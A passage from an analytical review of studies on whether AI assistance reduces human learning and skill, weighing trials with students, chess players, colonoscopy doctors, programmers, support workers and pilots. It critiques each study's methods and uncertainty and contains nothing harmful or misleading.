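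Lower effort can look the same as either. In the fraction experiments, pay didn't depend on the answers and skipping carried no penalty, so a small drop in motivation could easily have lowered scores. Students in the Turkish school had more reason to try, since the exam counted towards their grades, and the plain chatbot group still did worse. Low effort in the exam is therefore a less likely explanation there, although students may well have made less effort during practice.

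Researchers could separate these causes better with a longer unaided test. A contrast effect should be strongest on the first problem and then fade, whereas a gap caused by missed practice should last until people have made up that practice. Paying participants for correct answers would help show how much of the gap comes from a difference in effort. Researchers could also have some people practise alone for most of the session and give them the chatbot just before the test, so that they get most of the practice but still experience the full contrast when the chatbot is removed.

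A test in the same session can't show whether a loss lasts. A developer who scores 50% on a quiz about Trio may catch up within a day of using the library at work, or may keep asking a chatbot and never catch up. An immediate test can also miss a difference that appears only days later, as happened in Schmidt and Shapiro's experiment with delayed feedback.

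## Trials that test people days or months later

A test given days later can separate a passing reaction from a lasting difference in skill. By then, any contrast effect or annoyance at losing the chatbot should have worn off, so people who still do worse probably learned less or have forgotten more. Waiting also creates problems, because some people don't come back and the rest may study or use AI in the meantime.

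*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study in which 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and immediately afterwards judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by 21% while people were using it, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than in week 0.

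Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage people's long-term ability to spot fake news. But people's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot again, did not change significantly. That is the better measure of lasting skill because people had been away from the chatbot for some time. However, with only four items per test and no group without AI, the study would probably have missed a small change.

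### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT however they liked. The other half had to avoid AI and use sources such as course notes, textbooks and ordinary web search. At a follow-up session 45 days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

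Students who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% correctly, and the others 68.5%. The gap is 0.68 standard deviations, more than three times the gap in the better-controlled fraction experiment. Only 85 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. The groups lost almost equal numbers of students, which is reassuring, but different kinds of student may have dropped out of each.

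The shock of losing a chatbot can't plausibly explain a gap in test scores after 45 days. Barcaui also says that the ChatGPT users' knowledge faded faster, but they may have learned less to begin with. Nobody took a test at the end of the two weeks, so the experiment can't show how fast either group forgot. The published forgetting curves start both groups at an assumed 100%, so whichever group scored lower on day 45 was bound to have the steeper curve.

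The ChatGPT group reported studying less, at 3.2 hours on average compared with 5.8. Barcaui adjusted the scores for study time, still found a gap of 6.5 percentage points, and took this as evidence that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time. But the adjusted figures are inconsistent. Each group's study time was about 1.3 hours from the overall average, so the adjustment should have moved both scores by about the same amount. Instead, it lowered the comparison group's score by 3.5 points and raised the ChatGPT group's by only 1. The standard errors reported for the adjusted scores also imply a margin of error of at least 6.6 points, so the remaining gap could be zero. Shorter study could explain some or nearly all of the ChatGPT group's shortfall.

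Barcaui did not check whether students in the comparison group avoided AI, and most of them were frequent users. If some used it anyway, the measured gap is probably too small. Each student got one topic for the talk, but the test covered all the topics, so it is also unclear how closely the test matched what students had prepared.

### A supervised session with or without AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a lasting benefit instead. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got a short introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI and had ChatGPT open on their screens. The other half could not use AI. Supervisors watched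 both groups.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered five questions without help. Students who had worked without AI got 56.3% right, and having had access to AI raised scores by 6.7 percentage points. About a week later, 204 of the 211 students came back and answered ten new questions. The average for students who had worked without AI had fallen to 49.5%, but the gain from access was still 5.1 points, about 76% of the original. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations both times, because scores varied less on the longer test. Only seven students dropped out, so their absence can hardly have affected the result.

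Cheating may have inflated the gain on the immediate test. Students with AI access broke that test's rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes roughly estimate that this could account for up to a third of their advantage. If so, the gain without cheating was about 4.5 points, and there is no sign that it faded over the week.

AI seems to have helped by taking over some of the writing. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with access to AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, which would have helped with a test of facts and concepts. Having less writing practice did not seem to hurt their writing. Everyone wrote a second essay unaided a week later, and the students who had been allowed AI for the first one scored higher for style and relevance. Their essays also scored slightly higher for overall quality, though that difference could be due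 to chance.

About a third of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them. Their first essays were 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later the advantage was 0.02. The advantage shrank because the AI had written much of the first essay, not because the students had lost a skill. On the later knowledge test, they scored 0.19 standard deviations above the comparison group, while students who had used AI mainly for explanations scored 0.29 above it. That difference is too small and uncertain to show that asking for explanations teaches more, especially because students chose how to use the AI.

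### How both results could be right

Contractor and Reyes kept students in a room with little else to do, so the students could use any time they saved on writing to read, whereas Barcaui's students could stop once the talk was ready. Contractor and Reyes say their trial measures learning per unit of time, and that people who use AI to finish sooner might still learn less overall.

Barcaui's results are compatible with this. The questions had five options, so guessing alone would score about 20%. The ChatGPT users scored 37.5 points above that level after 3.2 hours of study, or nearly 12 points an hour. The others scored 48.5 points above it after 5.8 hours, or just over 8 an hour. The comparison is crude because students already knew something about AI and the first hours of study usually teach the most. But it gives no reason to think that students learned less from an hour of study with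 ChatGPT than from an hour without it.

The students also had different reasons to learn. At Middlebury they knew they would be assessed that day, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery. Barcaui's students had to give an ungraded talk and had no reason to expect a test. A student who only needs a presentable talk can let ChatGPT do much of the thinking, while one who expects a test has a reason to ask it for explanations.

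The difference in delay might matter too, since a benefit that lasts a week could be gone by day 45. Both trials are also small, so chance may have exaggerated their results.

Two other experiments with delayed tests had results that favour AI. In the first, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool. A day later, those who had used the tool had improved more on a writing test, although outside forecasters had predicted the opposite. Lira and colleagues argue that AI can teach by showing people good examples tailored to what they are writing. Contractor and Reyes put the advantage at 0.41 standard deviations. They calculate the same advantage for the second experiment, the code-generator study, on a test a week later. The beginners in that study had also practised by hand.

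### Help on demand in a chess course

The longest of these experiments on individual learners lasted twelve weeks. Stefanos Poulidis ran it with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had also worked on the Turkish school trial. They recruited 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, according to Glessmer's (2026) summary, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The players practised at home against a computer opponent matched to their level.

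The researchers randomised only whether players had a button they could click at any time to see the best move. According to the project's web page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, both groups got an alert whenever there was an important move to find. The alert didn't reveal the move, but players who missed it saw it afterwards with an explanation.

Players who had only the alerts improved by 64%, and those who also had the button for requesting help improved by 30%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers, reports that players with the button did better in training games but substantially worse when tested without AI. Their requests for help rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the last. The alerts-only group gradually caught up with them even in the training games.

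The difference seems to have lasted. Knowledge at Wharton reports that it still appeared in tests weeks after the training ended, but doesn't give its size at that point.

Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. More than half of the gap would remain, presumably because these players did less of the thinking in the games they played.

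Both groups improved, so the button reduced learning rather than causing a loss of skill. That reduction is relative to players who had AI alerts, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to train without AI. Glessmer reports that they also looked at students outside the study, who had no access to the platform and learned less than either group. That comparison is much weaker, because people who join a twelve-week course may already be more motivated, and the platform also gave them extra practice and the chance of bonuses of up to $150. So the experiment shows that players learned more with rationed help than with unlimited help, but not whether unlimited help is worse than none.

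The harm came mainly from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference, as the theory of desirable difficulties would predict. But players chose when to ask for help, so this finding is less certain than the overall gap. Being a stronger player did not reduce the harm, but players who had already been spending more hours a week on chess were harmed less.

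Many players knew the button was bad for them. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of those who had had the button chose no tips.

Results from a seven-week study of undergraduates also favour help that the system controls. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, gave all the students an AI-assisted test before teaching them the material, then randomly assigned them either to scheduled practice at recalling it or to studying with AI as they chose. Students with scheduled practice did better on the final test. Everyone had used AI at the start, so this study also can't show how students would have done without it.

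### When the AI only gives feedback

An AI can comment on people's attempts and leave all of the practice to them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 people hold three four-minute text conversations in which they tried to support an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job. Between conversations, an AI coach gave some participants feedback, while a control group got none. The coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations compared with the control group, and two short teaching videos raised them by 0.55.

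These gains appeared in the second and third conversations of the same session, minutes after the feedback. The coach did not help during the conversations, so the scores reflect unaided performance, but they don't show whether participants would still do better a week later. An AI scored the conversations on the same six habits that the coach's feedback covered, such as acknowledging feelings and not giving unwanted advice, so participants may have been following instructions they had just read.

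Individual results also varied a lot around the average. About 22% of coached participants improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of the control group. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer coaching could produce longer-lasting gains, but they didn't test this.

Gains in schools can be much smaller. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students in remedial mathematics used the Khan Academy practice site with an AI tutor set up to coach them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and some of that may have come from the practice site rather than the tutor. Mathematics scores and supportive messages are too different to compare directly, but the trial is a reason not to expect gains of 0.98 from ordinary schooling.

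### How long the effects last

The delayed tests make it hard to dismiss every shortfall as a reaction to losing the tool. Barcaui's result and the chess experiment both suggest that a shortfall can last for weeks. Benefits can also outlast access to AI, by at least a week in Contractor and Reyes's trial. An effect's duration is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be good or bad. That seems to depend more on whether people still do the work that the later test requires.

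None of these trials followed people long enough to show whether those who learned less eventually catch up, as a chess player might after another twelve weeks of playing without the button. Most participants were also learning something new, though Rani and colleagues tracked an ability people already had and found no significant change when people took the test before using the chatbot again. These trials are evidence that learning shortfalls last under some conditions, but they provide almost no evidence on whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

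## Records from AI systems in everyday use

Researchers have used records of ordinary work, such as hospital files and contest results, to study how AI use affects people who already have a skill. These records can cover years of practice and millions of tasks. But AI usually arrived in these settings alongside other changes, and some records don't show who used it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who perform colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any they find. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

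At the end of 2021, four Polish centres in a trial of AI in colonoscopy began using a system that marks suspected growths on the screen. For the trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

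| Period | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or 21% of its earlier level. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain. The rate fell at all four centres.

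Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they used it, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, a trial comparing their work with and without AI will overstate how much the AI helps.

### Other explanations for the fall

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, around the time the centres began using the AI. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain why the detection rate was lower even with the AI on. A decline in the doctors' performance that the AI only partly made up for would also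 explain it.

The patients differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the estimated effect of the AI. But the adjustment only grouped patients as under 60 or 60 and over, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible explanation, since the first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter.

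The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. On these figures, the five women account for about two-thirds of the fall. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, but they started from a high rate, and unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres that started highest. This could explain why the fall was concentrated among certain doctors and centres, but it doesn't make the overall fall any more likely to be chance than the margin of error already allows.

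Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that other results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The argument is weak for the total number of adenomas, which fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy. That is almost the same relative fall as in the detection rate. It missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

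Their argument is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are larger or closer to becoming cancer. The doctors found 0.062 per colonoscopy before the AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards, so any additional adenomas they missed may have been mostly small. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the margin of error was about half the rate, so a substantial fall could have gone undetected. Budzyń and colleagues had not calculated in advance how many patients they would need.

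### Lost skill or less attention

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. In the second period, each doctor performed an average of about 39 of the recorded colonoscopies with AI and about 34 without it. These figures leave out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, so actual AI use was somewhat higher. Still, someone who has done thousands of colonoscopies seems unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma after a few dozen with AI, while still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it.

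A doctor using AI could much more easily start looking less carefully than lose knowledge. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an AI system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. Both experiments concern attention rather than knowledge, but neither tested what happens after months of use.

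Unfortunately, the researchers had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their inspection of the bowel. If withdrawal times had become shorter, the doctors were probably hurrying, perhaps because they had come to rely on the AI or because they were busier. If the times had stayed the same, a loss of skill or concentration would be more plausible. The reason doctors missed adenomas affects how a hospital should respond, because a minimum inspection time might fix a lapse in attention but would do less for a doctor who no longer recognised what was on the screen.

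Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation", in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this view, doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths practise spotting them less and focus more on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. That may be happening, but none of the study's outcomes improved, and its researchers didn't measure how much of the wall the doctors exposed.

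Budzyń and two colleagues replied to the letters in the same issue. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said the field needs high-quality trials to find out whether the effect is real. That description is fair and more cautious than many of the articles and models that now use the 21% figure.

### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

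| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while they had the AI. Once they lost it, their detection rate was no different from the rate at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed at any point, though three of them got better and three got worse.

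This is the opposite of the Polish result, but the Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors nearly as large as the one in Poland. Its margin of error for them runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The AI also didn't help these doctors while they had it, so perhaps they never gave it enough attention to become dependent on it.

The less experienced doctors might have improved without any AI during the year and a half or so between their first and last phases. If so, a detection rate that stayed level would hide a learning shortfall, which the study could not reveal without a comparison group. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors might have improved little even without AI.

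Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland was real but temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for about half of their patients when the researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Mori worked on both studies, so he was well placed to compare them. A temporary decline would fit the idea that the Polish doctors' attention slipped, since attention should recover faster than a lost skill.

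It fits less well with a three-year study at a single Japanese centre, where only half of the examination rooms had AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without it, using matched patients. As in Poland, the doctors kept using AI for some patients while the researchers tracked how they did without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the centre introduced AI continued to improve, while the others showed no significant change.

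Over three years, doctors could improve for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a small harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the result, also noted that developers of the AI system had taken part in the study. But if a few months of part-time AI use reliably cut unaided detection by a fifth, three years of it should have caused some detectable decline. The Polish study justifies running a proper trial, but for now it is a poor basis for estimating how fast doctors lose their skills.

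### Study time and test scores on a mathematics platform

A learning platform can record how long students practise and test what they know. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Its main data cover 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic, made between 2015 and 2025 by students from about age ten to college.

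The records don't show whether a student used AI, so the researchers compared two types of problem. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move its parts on the screen, which was much harder to do with a chatbot. A general cause, such as a new curriculum, should have changed study time for both types. Chatbot use should have reduced it mainly for word problems, and only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

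College students' study time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, or about 27% over eleven quarters. The decline was 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students, with no detectable change among the youngest. Before ChatGPT, the older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so an existing trend can't explain the decline. Allowing for that trend makes the decline larger, about 36% for college students.

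Rismanchian and colleagues tested whether students needed less time because they had become better at word problems. They used 12.2 million answers from a related test that more than 400 American colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. Response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems among unsupervised students and did not change among supervised ones. Students who had become better at word problems would have been faster in both settings, so the unsupervised students were most likely using AI.

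The researchers then looked at whether students still knew the material. Most questions on the placement test depend on a student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison, but one in every 30 is chosen at random. On these random questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% when the test was supervised and rose by 85% when it wasn't. If students had previously got 60% of the word problems right, these changes would put supervised students at about 53% and unsupervised students at about 74%. A college that looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its applicants were getting much better at word problems.

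The evidence for the supervised decline comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, which is far less data than the headline figure of 3.2 million. In the same illustration, the supervised score could have fallen by anywhere from half a point to about 14 points. When the researchers modelled the change as one sudden drop instead of a steady decline, it was not quite statistically significant.

Rismanchian and colleagues treat the opposite results as strong evidence that AI caused both, arguing that no other single explanation predicts that scores would fall with supervision and rise without it. But each result could have a separate explanation. Cheating during the unsupervised test would raise those scores whatever students had learned beforehand, and something else could have lowered the supervised scores. For example, if the pandemic had weakened students' reading, they would have done worse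 on word problems but not on graphs. The supervised data begin in mid-2020, so they include no pre-pandemic years for comparison.

The study-time records and the test scores also come from different students, and Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show that any particular student used AI while practising and later failed a question because of it. They also didn't follow individual students from year to year, so the decline, if AI is responsible, would mean that recent students learned less about word problems than earlier ones did, not that anyone lost a skill.

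Even so, this is some of the best evidence that the pattern in the Turkish school trial also occurs outside experiments. Students practised less on the types of problem AI could do, and their supervised scores on those types were lower. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, but the result does not favour a company that sells online practice.

### Competitive programmers and an indirect sign of AI use

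Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise on hard puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating. The users in the study were already far better than average, and about a quarter had also reached the finals of the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils, or the International Collegiate Programming Contest, for university teams. Contestants must get through qualifying rounds to reach these finals, where supervisors prevent them from using AI.

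Codeforces doesn't record AI use either, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. A programmer working alone typically submits a solution, learns that it fails, fixes the mistake and tries again. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's solution will often succeed at once, but if that solution fails, they may not understand the code well enough to fix it quickly. Yao combined three signs of AI use into a score: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer new attempts within half an hour of a failure.

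A strong programmer also solves more problems at the first attempt, so the score might just measure skill. Yao checked this using data from before AI tools were available. Higher-rated users scored no higher on the three signs and, if anything, slightly lower. As individual users improved, their scores also changed far too little to explain the shift Yao found among newer users.

Other checks gave less support to AI as the explanation. Practice did move towards the AI-like pattern, but there was no sudden change when ChatGPT appeared, and the groups Yao compared were following different trends before then. Users who joined before any of the AI tools came out looked the same as later users did at a similar stage of their careers. The difference between the newest and oldest users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where a chatbot of the time would have been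 most likely to succeed. Yao concludes that AI alone doesn't explain the shift. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a particular person used AI.

Among users who had not reached either of the finals, those with higher scores improved more slowly. A score one standard deviation higher corresponded to a rating gain 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300 points. Among finalists, the score had no significant link to progress. The difference between the groups was largest for people who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared and close to zero for those who had started long before.

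Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their own effort in practice and learn little, while others keep working and use it for hints or explanations. Supervised qualifying rounds eliminate the people who learned little, so those who remain mostly use AI well. In line with this, finalists at the university contest who had started in the AI era did somewhat better if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern (p = 0.055). But this finding rests on only 67 people, and the contest is for teams of three, so teammates share a single result.

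The explanation is plausible, but Yao never observed either way of using AI. The same score is interpreted as a sign of harmful use among ordinary users and helpful use among finalists, mainly because their results differ. Finalists may also have had better coaches, or more reason to practise properly because they knew they would face a supervised contest.

The difference between the groups is also fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it disappeared when Yao dropped quick retries from the score. Finalists were more likely than others to stop practising and so leave the analysis. When Yao used looser rules about who counted as active, a higher score was associated with slower progress among finalists too. Yao calls the evidence suggestive.

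Codeforces ratings may partly reflect how well people use AI during contests, not just their unaided skill. Nobody supervises the rated contests, and although the site has banned AI in them since September 2024, it can't enforce the ban. Yao also included ordinary users only if their rating had at some point reached 1,400. This would exclude anyone who relied on AI so heavily that they never reached that rating, so the study may miss the people whom AI harmed most.

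### What happens when the assistant goes down

An outage removes an assistant without warning, at a time neither its users nor the researchers chose. This makes it a *natural experiment*, an unplanned event that roughly matches what a researcher would have set up. It most resembles the fraction experiments, in which participants lost the chatbot before the last three problems, except that people in an outage are doing their real jobs and may have used the assistant for months.

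The best-known example comes from customer-support workers who answered questions in text chats. Their AI system, trained on successful conversations, suggested replies based on what the most skilled workers did, and workers could use or ignore the suggestions. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that during occasional outages, workers who were used to the system still did better than workers who had never had it. Yao notes that they also handled chats faster than they had before getting the system. The workers therefore showed no sign of a learning shortfall or skill loss, and they seem to have learned from the suggestions.

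Neither comparison is perfect. Workers get faster with experience whether or not they have an assistant, so researchers have to allow for time in the job. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, and they may have favoured certain workers. An outage can also change the work. Customers may wait longer, for example, and workers may rush to clear the queue.

The result may not apply to experts either. The system mainly passed on the habits of skilled workers to novices. The most skilled workers mostly saw suggestions based on what they already did. If some of them had got out of practice, the average for all workers could easily have hidden it. An outage also tests people soon after they last used the assistant, so it can't show whether they would still remember the replies months later.

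The kind of help may explain why these workers kept a benefit when the Polish doctors perhaps did not. A suggested reply is a complete example of how to answer a customer, which the worker has to read before deciding whether to send it. A box around a suspected growth shows a doctor where to look but teaches an expert very little about how to search. Contractor and Reyes similarly found that students could learn from an assistant that explained things. But support workers and endoscopists differ in so many other ways that this explanation is only a guess.

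Outages are an underused source of evidence about how well people work without AI assistance. Any company whose staff rely on an assistant will have some, and its ordinary records may already show how well people worked during them. To find out whether its experts are losing their skills, however, a company would need to examine the experts' results separately and have records of their performance from before it introduced the assistant.

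### Why usage logs can't show skill change

AI companies hold records of people's conversations with their chatbots. These records are far larger than those of any of these researchers, and could be searched for signs that people are losing skills. Fan describes an analysis of 574,740 student conversations, about 47% of which were "direct", meaning that the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further discussion. Students most often handed over creating and analysing, which teachers usually regard as the more demanding kinds of thinking.

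Those figures don't measure what the students learned. A student who asks for a finished essay plan may be avoiding the only practice she would have got, or may already know how to write one and be short of time. The conversation could be identical in both cases, because even a complete log leaves out most of what the person is thinking.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot about a certain library every day in March and hardly ever in June. She may have learned the library, moved to a different project or switched to another company's chatbot. If she instead asks more often in June, she may have become dependent or taken on harder work. Better results don't show whether her own programming has improved, because they could come from a better model or more skilful prompts.

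An assistant's log covers only the time when the assistant is in use, so it doesn't record how people perform without it, however many conversations it contains.

Fan points out that chatbot records come mostly from skilled workers using abilities they already have, whereas trials have mostly tested students and beginners. Findings that workers get more done with AI and that students learn less with it may therefore both be correct, but determining whether those workers are losing their skills would require a separate study.

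Data from ALEKS and Codeforces could bring us closer to an answer because both platforms test their users, but they don't record whether people used AI to practise. Older tutoring programs avoid this problem because they routinely record each step a student takes and estimate how the student's skill changes. Fan found no large-scale study that linked people's conversations with general-purpose chatbots to the same people's later results on unaided tests.

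## Long-used automation and workers' own reports

Most trials of AI assistants last no more than a few months, so they can't show what happens to people who rely on one for years. Some pilots and accountants have relied on older automation for that long. Their systems follow fixed rules and take over less of the thinking than a chatbot can, so their experience is only a rough guide to the effects of AI.

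### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. This computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. A copilot followed instructions but did not point out mistakes.

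Casner and colleagues tested hand control by having the pilots fly some stretches without the autopilot and others without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. The pilots coped well. On arrival without either aid, they left the assigned course on only 1 of 48 occasions. They were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed on 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. They had more trouble with speed in the busier missed approach, where they were off on 12 of 32 occasions in one hand-flying condition and 2 of 32 in the other.

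The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All but one could still tune the equipment, but four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read off the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

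The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or neared a stall | Identified the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
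| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but many did not compare instruments, even when another one in the cockpit was correct. All five pilots who didn't check a second altimeter strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument showed the true speed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice, and the rest set it off between 4 and 13 times.

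### Why hand control held up better

Casner and colleagues attribute the difference to how people learn the two kinds of skill. Pilots practise scanning instruments and moving the controls until they can do both without thinking. "Once you learn them well they tend to stick around," Casner told Inside Science, comparing these skills to riding a bike. Keeping track of a flight takes deliberate thought each time, because the pilot has to remember what comes next and work out where the aircraft is.

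A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer supports this explanation. They trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand control had barely suffered, but they had forgotten much of the procedure. Hand-flying may also be easier to keep up because a drifting needle shows the pilot an error at once, whereas the cockpit may look no different when a pilot forgets to start a descent.

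Differences in practice could explain some of the gap. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep up their skills, but none practised navigating by beacons alone. However, only two ever practised without the flight director, and the group still flew fairly accurately without it.

The pilots' attention may matter too. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped regularly following the flight while the computer handled it. But they may have been less attentive in general, or tired that day. With 16 pilots,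 the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

Nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. It therefore can't establish how much skill they had lost, or that automation was the cause. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, so they had probably lost some of that skill. Three said they had not had much training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings, so some of the trouble there may have come from never fully learning the skill.

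### Accountants who lost their software

The accounting case is closer to office work with AI. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, interviewed staff at a Finnish company that keeps accounts for other firms. Part of the job was calculating depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and other assets lose each year. Finnish rules allow a firm to report one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another to the tax office, so an accountant has to track the difference from year to year.

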